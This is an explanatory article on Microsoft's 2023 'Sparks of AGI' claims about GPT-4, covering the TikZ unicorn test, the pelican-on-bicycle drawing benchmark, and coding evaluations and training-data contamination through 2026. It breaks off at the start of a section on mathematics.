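# The claim that GPT-4 showed early signs of artificial general intelligence

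## GPT-4 and what Microsoft's researchers claimed about it

*Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* is a 155-page paper about an early version of GPT-4, a text-generating program made by the company OpenAI. Fourteen Microsoft researchers released it in March 2023, the same month OpenAI announced GPT-4 publicly. They proposed that the program could reasonably count as an early, incomplete form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. Researchers don't agree on how to define AGI or test for it. Microsoft was the first large technology company to publish such a bold claim, according to a May 2023 New York Times report reprinted in the Khaleej Times as *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, so it also had a stake in the answer.

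### How a language model produces text

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that takes in text and computes the probability of each word that might come next. Strictly, it works with tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. To write a reply, it picks a likely word, adds it to the text and repeats the computation on the longer text until the reply is complete. In This American Life's *Greetings, People Of Earth*, a radio programme from June 2023, the reporter David Kestenbaum compared this to a phone keyboard that suggests "late" after someone has typed that they will be home. GPT-4 did not draft its reply first, and each word it produced, right or wrong, became part of the input alongside the user's question.

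The model learns to predict words through training. Engineers run it over an enormous body of text, compare each prediction with the word that actually follows, and adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make that word more probable. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual word. A probability of one in two gives an error of about 0.7, and one in twenty gives about 3. The average error over many words is called the loss. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives a formula, L(C) = aC^b + c, that relates the loss L to the amount of computation C spent on training. OpenAI's engineers fitted the formula to much smaller models, and it accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. It was harder to predict what a model with a given loss could do. The engineers could forecast GPT-4's success rate on most of a set of programming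 exercises, but they conceded that some abilities remained hard to predict, so these had to be tested on the finished model.

After this first stage, OpenAI trained the model further with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rated its replies and the training shifted it towards the kind they preferred. OpenAI disclosed little else. It withheld GPT-4's size, its hardware and the make-up of its training text, citing competition and safety.

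Sébastien Bubeck, the machine-learning theorist who led the Microsoft team, suggested how practice at guessing words might lead to intelligence in a 2023 interview for *AI Frontiers*, a Microsoft Research podcast. The training text was so large and varied, he said, that the only way to make sense of all of it was to become intelligent. As an example, he said that a neural network, the kind of adjustable program that underlies GPT-4, will solve systems of equations with three variables if trained on nothing else, but will fail at four or five. A network trained on the same equations plus all of Wikipedia will solve those too. He thought the variety of the data had forced the second network to find more general principles, and he dismissed the idea that it had learned from Wikipedia's article on linear equations. This is a reasonable interpretation of a toy problem, but it does not show that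 the same thing happened in GPT-4, and Bubeck offered his explanation only as a hypothesis that might take years or decades to check.

### Secret access in 2022

OpenAI showed GPT-4 to people at Microsoft well before the public heard of it. Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, had challenged OpenAI to build a model that could earn the top mark of five on the Advanced Placement biology exam, an American test for secondary-school pupils. He did not expect OpenAI to succeed quickly, but about six months later its staff brought an early GPT-4 to dinner at his house, as he recalled in a 2025 conversation for Microsoft Research. Greg Brockman of OpenAI gave Microsoft's researchers a demonstration on the same exam, using a version codenamed Davinci 3. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, said in a 2023 interview with Microsoft Research that he was struck by the explanations, which worked through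 causes and effects and repeatedly used the word "because". He asked his colleague Eric Horvitz, sitting beside him, where the causal analysis was coming from, and Horvitz did not know.

Lee and Bubeck both began as skeptics. In Microsoft Research's *The AI Revolution in Medicine, Revisited*, Lee recalled being annoyed with colleagues he thought had been fooled by the technology, and worrying that the company was about to bet heavily on it. Bubeck had spent a year trying to prove mathematically that models of this type could never reason. He brought a problem he believed no such model could solve to a meeting with Lee and Gates. Gates suggested trying it on the new model, which solved it immediately. These accounts make it harder to dismiss the paper as the work of enthusiasts who had already made up their minds. However, they are recollections by people whose employer had invested in the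 product, and a change of mind does not measure the model's abilities.

Lee chose a small group of researchers to study the model, starting with Bubeck. According to This American Life, the model reached Microsoft in September 2022, and everyone with access had to sign a confidentiality agreement. They could discuss it only with one another, so some met every Friday in a conference room to compare what they had seen. Meanwhile, Microsoft was preparing to build GPT-4 into its products, including a new version of its search engine, Bing, in which the model could run web searches when it lacked information.

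The team studied a different version of GPT-4 from the one released to the public in March 2023. It worked with text only, whereas the GPT-4 that OpenAI announced could also take images as input. It also lacked the later training against hate speech, misinformation and other unwanted output. In its safety tests, OpenAI distinguishes "GPT-4-early", which it had trained to follow instructions, from "GPT-4-launch", which it had trained further to be helpful and harmless. Microsoft's copy resembles the early version but may not have been identical to it. Lee recalled that the model changed steadily over the months and made things up less and less often.

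Microsoft said that the public version was less powerful than the one its researchers had tested. OpenAI's measurements support this only in part. Training on human judgements left the model's average score on multiple-choice exam questions unchanged but worsened its calibration, the match between the confidence a model assigns to its answers and the share of them that are right. Outside researchers had no access to the version in the paper, so they could not repeat the experiments on it.

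### A weaker claim and a stronger one

In the paper's abstract, the team wrote that GPT-4 belongs to a new group of language models, along with OpenAI's earlier chatbot ChatGPT and Google's PaLM, that show "more general intelligence" than previous AI systems. Researchers can test this by giving older and newer systems the same wide range of tasks, without settling what intelligence is. OpenAI did much the same with exams, comparing GPT-4 with its predecessor, GPT-3.5. On a simulated American bar exam, GPT-4 scored around the top tenth of human candidates and GPT-3.5 around the bottom tenth. GPT-4 also did better on most of the other exams, though the two models earned the same low mark in English literature and GPT-4 did slightly worse on one mathematics competition for school pupils. The weaker claim, that GPT-4 was more general than earlier systems, still had good support from the start.

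The stronger claim is that it makes sense to regard GPT-4 as AGI in an "early (yet still incomplete)" form. Higher scores cannot settle this claim, because it depends on how AGI is defined and how much a system can lack and still count as an incomplete version of it. The team based the claim on the range of tasks GPT-4 could handle and on its performance, which they called "strikingly close to human-level performance". They took their working definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement. Bubeck was a little more guarded in the Microsoft Research interview. When his host distinguished a lower-case sense of AGI from a capital-letter one, Bubeck agreed that GPT-4 fit the lower-case sense, because it remembered nothing from one session to the next and could not easily learn new concepts. The word "sparks" is also somewhat tentative. Bubeck and Lee told the New York Times that they had been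 unsure how to describe the system's behaviour and chose the phrase because they thought it would capture the imagination of other researchers.

The abstract lists mathematics, coding, vision, medicine, law and psychology among the fields in which GPT-4 could solve new and difficult tasks. This version of GPT-4 could not take in pictures, so for vision the team had it draw by writing computer code. The body of the paper begins with the model's command of language, then covers programming and mathematics, games, the use of outside tools such as a search engine or a calculator, and how well GPT-4 could work out what people think and want.

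The researchers reported many failures. They devoted a section to GPT-4's inability to plan ahead, which they attributed to its generating text one word at a time, and they found mistakes in simple arithmetic. GPT-4 also still hallucinated, meaning that it confidently stated invented facts. When asked where to find the McDonald's at Seattle's airport, it named gate C2, but the restaurant is at B3. Among the abilities it lacked, they listed long-term memory, continual learning and a reliable sense of when an answer might be wrong. Bubeck added in his interview that GPT-4 could not yet produce new knowledge, such as a proof of a theorem that no human could prove, and that this would be the clearest demonstration of intelligence. The team suggested that progress towards AGI might need "a new paradigm that moves beyond next-word prediction".

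### Why the team set benchmarks aside

Researchers normally compare AI systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and GPT-3.5 scored 70.0%. If test questions or their answers appear in a system's training data, a problem researchers call contamination, its score may reflect memory rather than skill.

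Bubeck told Microsoft Research that contamination had made the familiar benchmarks useless for testing GPT-4. Nobody on his team knew exactly what OpenAI had trained it on, and the training data might have included all of them. His one concrete piece of evidence was that GPT-4 could reproduce an identifying code hidden in the files of BIG-bench, a large suite of tests released by Google. The suite's creators had added the code so that developers could keep the material out of their training data and others could detect it if they had not. Bubeck concluded that GPT-4 had been trained on the whole of BIG-bench. OpenAI's engineers made the narrower finding that portions of the suite had been mixed into the training data by mistake, and they left BIG-bench out of their results. Either way, the suite was no longer a reliable test of GPT-4, although reproducing the code does not by itself show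 that the model had memorised any answers.

OpenAI thought it could manage contamination. Its engineers scored each exam with and without the questions that had appeared in GPT-4's training data, and reported the lower score. This method requires access to the training data, which the Microsoft team did not have. Bubeck's caution therefore made sense, though it does not show that every published score was worthless.

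Bubeck also complained that the tests were too easy, and that GPT-4 "crushes all of them". That was an exaggeration, since OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored two out of five in Advanced Placement English literature and between the 6th and 12th percentiles on the AMC 10, a mathematics competition for school pupils. He had a stronger objection to exams made for people, which is that they rely on assumptions that are true of any human candidate. Professional exams don't check whether a candidate will remember today's work tomorrow, because people do, so GPT-4 could pass one and still lack that ability. He added that some abilities can't be marked against an answer key. If a benchmark asks for a film review and stores one written by a person, a model that writes a better but quite different review may lose marks.

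Bubeck and his colleagues therefore made up tasks that they believed GPT-4 could not have seen, and judged the replies by reading them. In one, they asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail stably. ChatGPT proposed balancing the nail on the bottle and putting the eggs on the nail. GPT-4 laid the book flat, arranged the eggs on it in three rows of three, rested the laptop on the eggs and put the bottle on top, with the nail standing on the bottle's cap. The contrast supports the weaker claim more vividly than a table of scores could, but it comes from a single question with one reply from each model. Giving up benchmarks removed the contaminated questions, but also the fixed sample and the scoring rule. The researchers acknowledged in their introduction that their approach was subjective and informal.

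### First reactions

The warmest responses came from people who had worked with the model. Ronen Eldan, a Microsoft mathematician, told This American Life that he had at first thought it was just good at bluffing, but after long mathematical conversations he had no arguments left against the idea that it understood. Lee was amazed but still would not say that it truly understood. The claim met a good deal of scorn outside Microsoft. Gary Marcus, a scientist and longtime critic of the field, replied the day after the release that Microsoft had issued a press release "masquerading as science". In *A GPT-4 Fanfiction Novella* (2023), an episode of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, the podcast she hosts with the sociologist Alex Hanna, the linguist Emily Bender called the paper a fan fiction novella and apologised to writers of fan fiction for the comparison. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University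 also saw it as a publicity pitch in the format of a research paper. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told WIRED that the paper described "some interesting phenomena" but followed them with over-the-top claims, according to the Siebel School's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023). The psychologist Alison Gopnik agreed that systems like GPT-4 were powerful but doubted that they should be thought of as competing with people. Several researchers who had read the paper told Kestenbaum that establishing intelligence would take many kinds of experiment that nobody had yet done.

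## The unicorn drawn in code

A drawing experiment won Bubeck over. His team had begun with mathematical puzzles and requests to analyse poetry, but he told Microsoft Research that each good answer left him wondering whether something like it was already on the internet. One night he woke up and asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn, an animal his three-year-old daughter loved. The model could produce only text, so he asked for the picture in TikZ, a language for drawing with typed commands.

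### How TikZ turns text into a picture

TikZ is part of LaTeX, the typesetting system that many mathematicians use for their papers. A typical TikZ command names a shape, sets its colour and gives its position as coordinates on a grid. A program called a compiler then turns the commands into a picture. These four lines are an invented example, much simpler than a finished drawing:

```
\fill[pink] (0,0) ellipse (2 and 1);
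\fill[pink] (1,-2.5) rectangle (1.4,-0.6);
\fill[pink] (1.9,1) ellipse (0.8 and 0.5);
\fill[yellow] (1.8,1.4) -- (2.2,1.4) -- (2.1,2.4) -- cycle;
```

The body is a pink oval centred at (0,0), reaching two units to each side and one unit up and down. A rectangle below it forms a leg, with its top end overlapping the underside of the body. The head is a smaller oval at the upper right. The last command draws the horn, a yellow triangle, by joining three points and closing the outline.

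The line of code that draws the horn doesn't refer to the head. The two meet only because their numbers agree, so moving the head two units to the left without changing the horn would leave the horn detached. GPT-4 had to produce numbers like these piece by piece. It could use the lines it had already written, but it never saw the picture; Bubeck ran the compiler himself.

The drawing was crude but recognisable. This American Life described a unicorn with an oval body, four rectangular legs with small squares for hooves, a mane, and an oval head with a tiny yellow triangle on top. Bubeck was struck by how abstract it was. GPT-4 had drawn the parts that make something a unicorn, and he took this as evidence that the model had the concept of a unicorn.

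Bubeck's argument depended on the drawing being new. He was "pretty sure" that there was no TikZ unicorn online, because he couldn't imagine who would draw one in a mathematical language. If GPT-4 had nothing to copy, it must have worked out the drawing from what it had learned about unicorns. Bubeck contrasted this with earlier image-recognition networks, which could tell cats from dogs but might change their answer after a tiny alteration to the picture. Researchers had concluded that those networks lacked a real concept of a cat. The contrast is suggestive, but researchers had searched for alterations that would fool the image networks, whereas GPT-4 had succeeded at an ordinary request.

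### Putting the horn back

Ece Kamar, another of the Microsoft researchers, told This American Life that she was at first sure GPT-4 was reproducing a pink unicorn it had memorised. Bubeck responded with a follow-up experiment. The researchers deleted the horn from the drawing's code and turned the unicorn to face the other way. They then gave the edited code to a new session of GPT-4, which had no record of the original drawing, and asked it to add the unicorn's missing horn. GPT-4 put the horn on the head.

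This is better evidence than the original drawing. In the invented example above, turning the unicorn round would reverse the sign of every horizontal coordinate, so the centre of the head would move from 1.9 to −1.9. A model that repeated the old horn command would leave a triangle floating above the animal's rump. To place the horn correctly, a model has to identify the head in the code and calculate where its top is.

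How hard this was depends on what else the code contained. Programmers often add comments that label the parts of a drawing, and the word "head" beside the right oval would have given away much of the answer. Kamar recalled that the researchers could "strip down all of the code", which may mean they removed such labels. This American Life described one success with one figure. In a fuller test, the researchers would have shuffled the shapes many times, or asked for a horn on the tail, and counted the failures.

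### Was there anything to copy?

TikZ code for a unicorn of sorts existed more than three years before Bubeck's experiment. *The TikZducks package* (2019), samcarter's manual for code that draws rubber ducks, includes an example of a pink "unicorn duck" with long hair. The project grew out of an answer on a website for LaTeX users, and two widely used LaTeX distributions include the code, so copies were easy to find.

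There is no sign that GPT-4 copied the horned duck, which is a different drawing from a four-legged unicorn. But the duck's existence shows that Bubeck's intuition about what people would draw in TikZ was unreliable. It also makes a milder explanation more plausible, that GPT-4 combined fragments of other drawings. The duck code marks the positions of the head, wing, bill and tail by name. *The TikZlings package* (2022), by the same programmer, adds about two dozen ready-made figures, including a pig, a sheep and a rhino, and lets users recolour named parts such as a bat's ears or feet. Its list of figures includes no horse or unicorn. Still, a model trained on code like this would have had many examples of how to build an animal from simple shapes, and it could have learned from ordinary prose that a unicorn resembles a horse with a horn on its forehead.

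Outsiders can't check any of this against GPT-4's training data, which OpenAI hasn't disclosed. A web search might find a TikZ unicorn, but failing to find one would prove little, since pages disappear and developers may use material that was never public. OpenAI could search its own training text for code resembling the drawing. Without that search, outsiders have to rely on experiments like the one with the missing horn, in which a memorised answer would be wrong.

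The drawing and the follow-up make it very unlikely that GPT-4 was reproducing a complete unicorn drawing from memory. They don't rule out that it combined verbal facts about unicorns with familiar ways of drawing other animals. Whether this counts against Bubeck depends on what he meant by a concept. If having a concept means knowing a thing's parts and how they fit together well enough to use that knowledge in an unfamiliar medium, then combining facts this way is a good part of having a concept. A skeptic could reply that the side view of a four-legged animal is a standard layout, and that GPT-4 only needed to add a triangle to it. On that view, what matters is how well GPT-4 could depart from the layout.

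One way to find out is to ask for animals with the wrong parts. *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025) tested ChatGPT's image generator with prompts such as a rabbit with four ears. When a picture was wrong, the tester described the mistake and let the system try again, up to three tries in total. The system failed on 11 examples in November 2024. In July 2025 it failed on only four of those, plus one new problem. Image generators learn from pictures and don't have to write coordinates, so these results can't establish what early GPT-4 had learned from text. Asking for such animals in TikZ would have been a much stronger test of Bubeck's idea than asking for another ordinary unicorn.

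### Repeating the experiment

Bubeck's prompt was easy to reuse once OpenAI had released GPT-4. Prompt Engineering Guide's *Drawing TiKZ Diagram* offers it as a test of code generation, with a short program that sends it to the public model. Running the program would not exactly repeat the original experiment, because the public GPT-4 had gone through further training. The program also sets the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, to 1, so the quality of the unicorn can vary between attempts. A fair comparison between versions of the model would need many drawings from each.

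The prompt is less useful for testing newer models because it is no longer novel. This American Life published the picture on its website, and anyone can copy the request from the guide. The fame of the first unicorn may therefore have influenced one drawn by a model trained after 2023. The follow-up with the horn would be a better test, since a tester can move the parts to positions that nobody has published.

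### A pelican on a bicycle

Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, has made a similar task famous. For several years he has asked major new models to generate "an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". SVG is a text format for pictures that, much like TikZ, places shapes by coordinates. The pelican is harder to draw than the unicorn because the model has to keep track of which parts touch and which are in front. A convincing rider has its feet on the pedals, one leg on each side of the frame and perhaps a wing on the handlebars.

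Some models write out a plan before they draw. In a November 2025 run that Willison posted on the code-sharing site GitHub as simonw (2025), a model first divided the scene into a pelican and a bicycle. Its plan was to make the bicycle from rectangles and circles, with a rectangle for the main frame. This looks very much like assembly from verbal descriptions, although a written plan may not match the computation behind a drawing. It also shows how that approach can go wrong, since a normal bicycle frame is closer to a pair of triangles.

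In *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* (2025), Willison still called even the best models' pelicans "laughably awful", though he liked one by GPT-5 that had a properly shaped bicycle and a bird that was clearly pedalling. Readers kept asking him whether AI companies were training their models on his prompt. He replied that they would get caught, because if a model drew an excellent pelican, he would test it on other creatures and vehicles. He also quoted a denial by Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI.

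In *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, Castillo (2026) did that check systematically. He combined eight animals with six vehicles to make 48 prompts, including Willison's, and ran each prompt three times on seven models from different companies, which produced 1,008 drawings. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated the animal, the vehicle and the action in each drawing from 1 to 5. If a company had trained on Willison's prompt, its pelicans, its bicycles or its pelicans on bicycles should have been better than expected from the rest of its drawings.

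Pelicans ranked sixth of the eight animals, bicycles ranked fifth of the six vehicles, and the pelican on a bicycle ranked 42nd of the 48 combinations. Some things are harder to draw than others, so Castillo also fitted a statistical model that accounted for the difficulty of each combination and each company's general skill. No company had a statistically significant advantage on pelicans or on the exact combination. Gemini 3.5 Flash did 0.27 points better on bicycles, but with 21 such tests, chance alone would produce about one result of that kind.

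Castillo also looked for signs of a memorised scene. All 21 pelicans on bicycles faced right, but this is weak evidence of memorisation because facing right was common in the other pictures too. It occurred in 81% of all drawings with bicycles, 78% of those with pelicans, and 20 of 21 cases each for antelopes and pelicans on scooters.

The test could have missed a modest advantage, because its margins of error averaged about 0.6 points either way and Castillo didn't check whether the judging model would give the same picture the same score twice. More importantly, he could not detect general training in SVG, because it would improve a company's drawings of every animal and vehicle together. Willison (2026), in *22nd July 2026*, praised the study and called his own benchmark "deeply unscientific".

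The study also shows how well models handled shape and space in mid-2026. The judge found a missing or disconnected part, such as a pedal or a frame that didn't reach both axles, in two-thirds of the bicycle pictures. Boats, scooters and skateboards never received either of the two lowest vehicle ratings. Some of the poor scores for planes had more to do with language than with drawing, because models often took "plane" to mean a flat surface and stood the animal on it.

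One of the seven models, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, accepts only text as input, according to Willison (2026), as did the GPT-4 that Bubeck tested. Castillo thought its first pelican on a bicycle was slightly better than its other drawings and liked its heron on a skateboard. A model evidently doesn't need to accept images to draw decent ones in code. That supports part of Bubeck's interpretation of the unicorn, although GLM-5.2's training data may have included a great deal of drawing code.

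### What a good drawing indicates now

By November 2026 the best models drew the pelican well. Willison (2026) judged that GPT-6.2 Astra had produced a good bird on a good bicycle, with a wing on the handlebars and its feet on the correct sides of the frame. Claude Fable 5.2 also did well, apart from a slightly misplaced pouch. At its highest reasoning setting, however, it used up 128,000 tokens without returning a picture. Other models still made spatial mistakes. GLM-5.4 drew a bicycle that didn't look as if it could steer, and Kimi K3.1 Pro put both of the pelican's legs on the same side of the frame.

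Part of the improvement comes from letting models do more work before they answer. Gemini 4 Hydrogen drew a plain, flat pelican with 5,311 tokens of output. At a higher setting it used 31,477 tokens, and Willison thought the result could compete with the one from Gemini 4 Neon, a more expensive model. But he found no clear relationship between reasoning level and picture quality in Meta's Muse Ember.

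The pelican is a poor guide to a model's general ability. In April 2026, Willison preferred the pelican from a small Qwen model running on his laptop to one from Claude Opus 4.7, and he presented this as a warning to anyone who took his test seriously. Companies can also train models to draw SVGs. Willison (2026) noted that Google was the only lab he knew of that had invested specifically in SVG, and that its staff had boasted about their pelicans. Bubeck found the unicorn remarkable because he believed that GPT-4 had picked up the ability without anyone teaching it to draw unicorns. Special training in SVG doesn't make a model's skill less real, but it makes a good pelican much weaker evidence of that kind of generality.

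Because Gemini's pelicans had been great for some time, Willison has since added a harder request. He also asked Gemini 4 Carbon for a three-dimensional animation, using real map data, in which Yonkers, a city just north of New York, stands up as a giant robot and stomps around Manhattan, Queens and Brooklyn. This prompt still showed differences between the leading models, with Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon turning the city into a robot more convincingly than GPT-6.2 Astra did. But Willison publishes his prompts along with the results, so the developers of the next models can read this one too.

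## The programming tests

Programs are easier to mark than drawings because a computer can run them on test cases and check the results. Bubeck made one of his boldest claims about programming when his host on the Microsoft Research podcast asked for something GPT-4 did better than people. He answered that it was "absolutely superhuman at coding". He gave a loose example, in which a user hands GPT-4 a well-known collection of film reviews and it thinks up ways to analyse them, such as grouping the films by director. His team had more solid evidence, but most of it points to a lower level of skill.

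### Mock interviews and fresh problems

The team put GPT-4 through mock interviews for software engineering jobs at Amazon, Google and Meta. It passed them all, and Bubeck said it did better than every human user of the practice website on the Amazon questions. He warned against concluding that Amazon could hire GPT-4 as an engineer, because job interviews, like professional exams, assume a candidate who remembers previous work. Beating the website's users is also less impressive because they are there to practise and some are presumably beginners.

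The interview questions came from LeetCode, a website with many short programming problems. Many of the questions could have been in GPT-4's training text, along with their solutions. For a separate test, the team therefore picked 100 LeetCode problems posted after 8 October 2022, which they said was after GPT-4's main stage of training. In *Comparing large language models and human programmers for generating programming code*, Hou and Ji (2024) give the team's results and OpenAI's own results by LeetCode's difficulty labels (easy, medium or hard). Hou and Ji also tested the public GPT-4 on 84 problems from LeetCode contests held after September 2021.

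| Test of GPT-4 | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft team, one attempt | 68.2% | 40.0% | 10.7% |
| Microsoft team, five attempts | 86.2% | 60.0% | 14.3% |
| OpenAI | 75.6% | 26.3% | 6.7% |
| Hou and Ji, one attempt | 81% | 44% | 7% |
| Hou and Ji, five attempts | 86% | 58% | 15% |
| Hou and Ji, five attempts with feedback | 100% | 86% | 33% |

These scores support the weaker claim well. Another group had measured GPT-3.5 at 58%, 18% and 1%, so GPT-4 was clearly better at problems of medium difficulty. But GPT-4 still failed most of the hard problems on a practice site, so it was not a superhuman programmer.

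Hou and Ji came about as close to repeating the Microsoft experiment as outsiders could. Although they used different problems and the public model, their plain five-attempt scores are within two percentage points of Microsoft's at every difficulty level. These results don't support Microsoft's remark that the public version was less powerful. Scores also depended heavily on the test setup. In the runs in the last row of the table, GPT-4 could execute its code before submitting it and received LeetCode's error message after each failure, which more than doubled its success rate on hard problems.

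Comparing GPT-4 with people is harder. The Microsoft team used LeetCode's acceptance rate, which is the share of all submissions that pass, and conceded that many of those submissions may be copies of published solutions. Copying makes people look better than they are, but the rate also understates their ability by counting every failed draft from someone who later solves the problem.

Hou and Ji used a better method, running GPT-4, with feedback, on the problems from 26 past contests and working out where it would have placed among the human participants. It ranked above the 90th percentile in 18 contests and reached the top 100 in three that each had more than 18,000 participants. This is the strongest support for Bubeck's phrase from the period when GPT-4 was current. Its speed helped, because LeetCode breaks ties by time and Hou and Ji counted only one minute for each attempt, plus the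 usual five-minute penalty for a failed one. A person who solved the same problems at a human pace would have ranked lower.

### Before and after September 2021

Contamination is a particular danger in programming tests. Codeforces, another contest website, publishes competitors' solutions after each contest, and programmers copy problems and answers into their own collections on GitHub. Training data that includes these pages may contain many correct answers to a single problem.

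Searching the training text for the test questions doesn't reliably catch this. OpenAI took three random 50-character strings from each question and looked for exact matches. In *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, published on AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called the method brittle because it would miss a copy with different names and numbers. It would also miss a page that gave a solution without repeating the question.

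Outsiders couldn't search GPT-4's training text. Marcus, in *GPT-4’s successes, and GPT-4’s failures*, complained that without knowing what was in it, nobody could anticipate which problems the model would solve. But OpenAI had disclosed that the training data mostly ended in September 2021, which made a date split possible. In a date split, the tester compares the model's success rates on problems from before and after the cutoff. If the two groups are equally difficult and the model relies on general skill, the rates should be about the same. If it relies on answers it has seen, its success rate should drop at the cutoff.

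Horace He, whose result Narayanan and Kapoor reported, tested GPT-4 on 20 problems from the easiest category on Codeforces. It solved all ten from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. The sample is small, but the result is hard to explain by luck. If the problems' dates made no difference, the chance that the ten it solved would be exactly the ten older ones is 1 in 184,756.

Narayanan and Kapoor then looked more closely at problems from 2021. GPT-4 could regularly solve easy problems from before 5 September, but none from after 12 September. They also gave the model the title of a Codeforces problem, and it replied with a link to the correct contest, though the round number was off by one. The model had no internet access, so it must have memorised the link. This proves that it had memorised something about the problem, but not necessarily a solution.

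OpenAI used recent problems for its own Codeforces test, so problems GPT-4 had memorised didn't inflate the result. GPT-4's rating was 392, in the bottom 5% of competitors.

### Were the newer problems harder?

A fall in scores at the cutoff doesn't by itself prove contamination. Contest organisers may set harder problems as competitors improve, and even a model with no memorised answers would then do worse on newer problems. The sharpness of the fall counts against this explanation, since Codeforces is unlikely to have become much harder within a week.

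To control for difficulty, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023), several of whom worked at Microsoft, compared older and newer Codeforces problems within the same difficulty band. In every band, GPT-4's success rate was much lower on problems published after its September 2021 training cutoff. Difficulty could still vary within a band, but the differences would have to be large and begin at the cutoff to explain the drop.

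*Unmasking the giant* (2023) compared models and humans on coding questions that the models had probably seen in training and on others that they probably had not. On medium questions about data structures, the human success rate was 54.5% for the first group and 45.7% for the second, so the second group seems to have been somewhat harder. GPT-4's success rate fell much further, from 64% to 35%. The paper also reports that an older GPT-3 model did about as well on the familiar questions when parts of them were missing. Removing that information should have made the questions harder to answer unless the model remembered the answers.

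The most thorough analysis of GPT-4, *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023), used the popularity of problems as well as their dates. It counted how often each of about 8,100 Codeforces problems appeared on GitHub and estimated how that count related to the share of test cases GPT-4's program passed, controlling for difficulty. For problems from before the training cutoff, each one-unit increase in the logarithm of the count raised the odds of passing by 4.5%. For later problems, the estimated effect was zero. This difference is easier to explain if GPT-4 had learned from the copies on GitHub than if popular problems were simply clearer or more natural to program, since that advantage should have persisted after the cutoff.

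Roberts and colleagues could not rule out some hidden factor that changed over time. They also found evidence of real skill, because GPT-4 still did better on easier problems after the cutoff, much as human programmers do. A model that could only recite memorized solutions would have failed equally at every level of difficulty. The date split therefore shows only that results on old problems exaggerated GPT-4's ability.

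A recently posted problem isn't necessarily new. An interview question may pass between programmers for years before a website posts it, so GPT-4's training data could include an earlier version. This applies to the Microsoft team's 100 LeetCode problems too, although GPT-4's low scores on the hard ones suggest that any earlier exposure didn't help much.

### A test that keeps adding problems

Developers train each new model on more recent text, so new problems soon stop being new to the models. Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LiveCodeBench*, therefore built a benchmark to which new problems can be added. They collected problems from contests on LeetCode, Codeforces and AtCoder and recorded each contest's date, so that testers can use only problems published after a model's training cutoff. The first large version had 511 problems from May 2023 to May 2024, all published long after GPT-4's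 cutoff.

The public GPT-4 solved 78.4% of the easy problems, 21.2% of the medium ones and 2.3% of the hard ones. Its overall score was 33.9%, and only newer OpenAI models did better. Jain and colleagues took the problems mainly from contests for beginners and ordinary competitors, and left out any they thought were too hard for even the best models.

In another test, GPT-4 received a program and an input and had to give the output. It was right 44.3% of the time when it answered directly and 64.8% when it first wrote out the steps. The programs were only a few lines long and avoided heavy arithmetic, so a patient programmer could work through them by hand.

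DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter coding model also did much worse on newer problems, solving about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 but almost none from that September, the month after its estimated training cutoff. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, also did worse on LeetCode problems published after its cutoff. Neither model showed a similar fall on AtCoder problems. Contamination can evidently differ from one website to another, so a clean result on one is little evidence that the others are clean.

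### From puzzles to real projects

Even a new contest problem tests only a small part of a programmer's work. It comes with a complete description, examples of the right output and often a template for the code. The answer is a short program that nobody has to read again, and it counts as correct if it passes the tests. Hou and Ji pointed out that their study didn't cover designing a large system, maintaining it or managing a project. Narayanan and Kapoor objected similarly to the professional exams OpenAI had given GPT-4, arguing that exam questions resemble one another more than they resemble a professional's daily work.

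Changing an existing project is a different kind of task. Suppose a user reports that a calendar program shows some meetings an hour late. A programmer has to find the cause among perhaps thousands of files and correct it without breaking anything that depends on the old behaviour. The change should also match the style of the surrounding code, because other people will work on it later. In an open-source project, the maintainers read the change and decide whether to merge it into the project, and they may well reject one that passes every test.

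The software company Cognition built a benchmark around that decision in 2026. Its *Introducing FrontierCode* describes 150 tasks, with standards that more than 20 maintainers of open-source projects helped to set. About 40 hours of work went into each task. A change passes only if it has no fault that would lead a maintainer to refuse it. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the model receives a real project and a description of one problem, and works on its own. The grading checks whether the change passes hidden tests, leaves existing features intact, is tidy and follows the project's conventions.

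Scores can be much lower under these stricter standards. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, an earlier benchmark of real software tasks, but only 29.3% on FrontierCode, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of grading alone. But Cognition found that its grading accepted bad changes 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro's, which suggests that part of the higher score came from code that maintainers would have rejected. Maintainers also send back plenty of work by people, especially newcomers to a project, so the low score doesn't show that the model is worse than human programmers.

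Models can now do some large jobs far faster than any team. Stripe, a payments company, reported that Fable 5 made a change throughout a codebase of 50 million lines in one day, work that would have taken a whole team more than two months by hand. This is a customer's account that Anthropic included in a product announcement, and a change of this type may repeat similar edits in many places, where speed matters most. Still, nothing GPT-4 did in 2023 came close.

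"Superhuman" was a fair word for the speed at which GPT-4 wrote code, and Bubeck could have defended it for short, familiar tasks, but it was wrong as a description of GPT-4's programming ability. GPT-4 beat most contest participants when it had feedback and several attempts, but it solved very few hard new problems and ranked near the bottom on Codeforces. The word suits the models of 2026 much better, though even Claude Fable 5 couldn't be relied on to write a change that a project's maintainers would accept.

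## The mathematics problems

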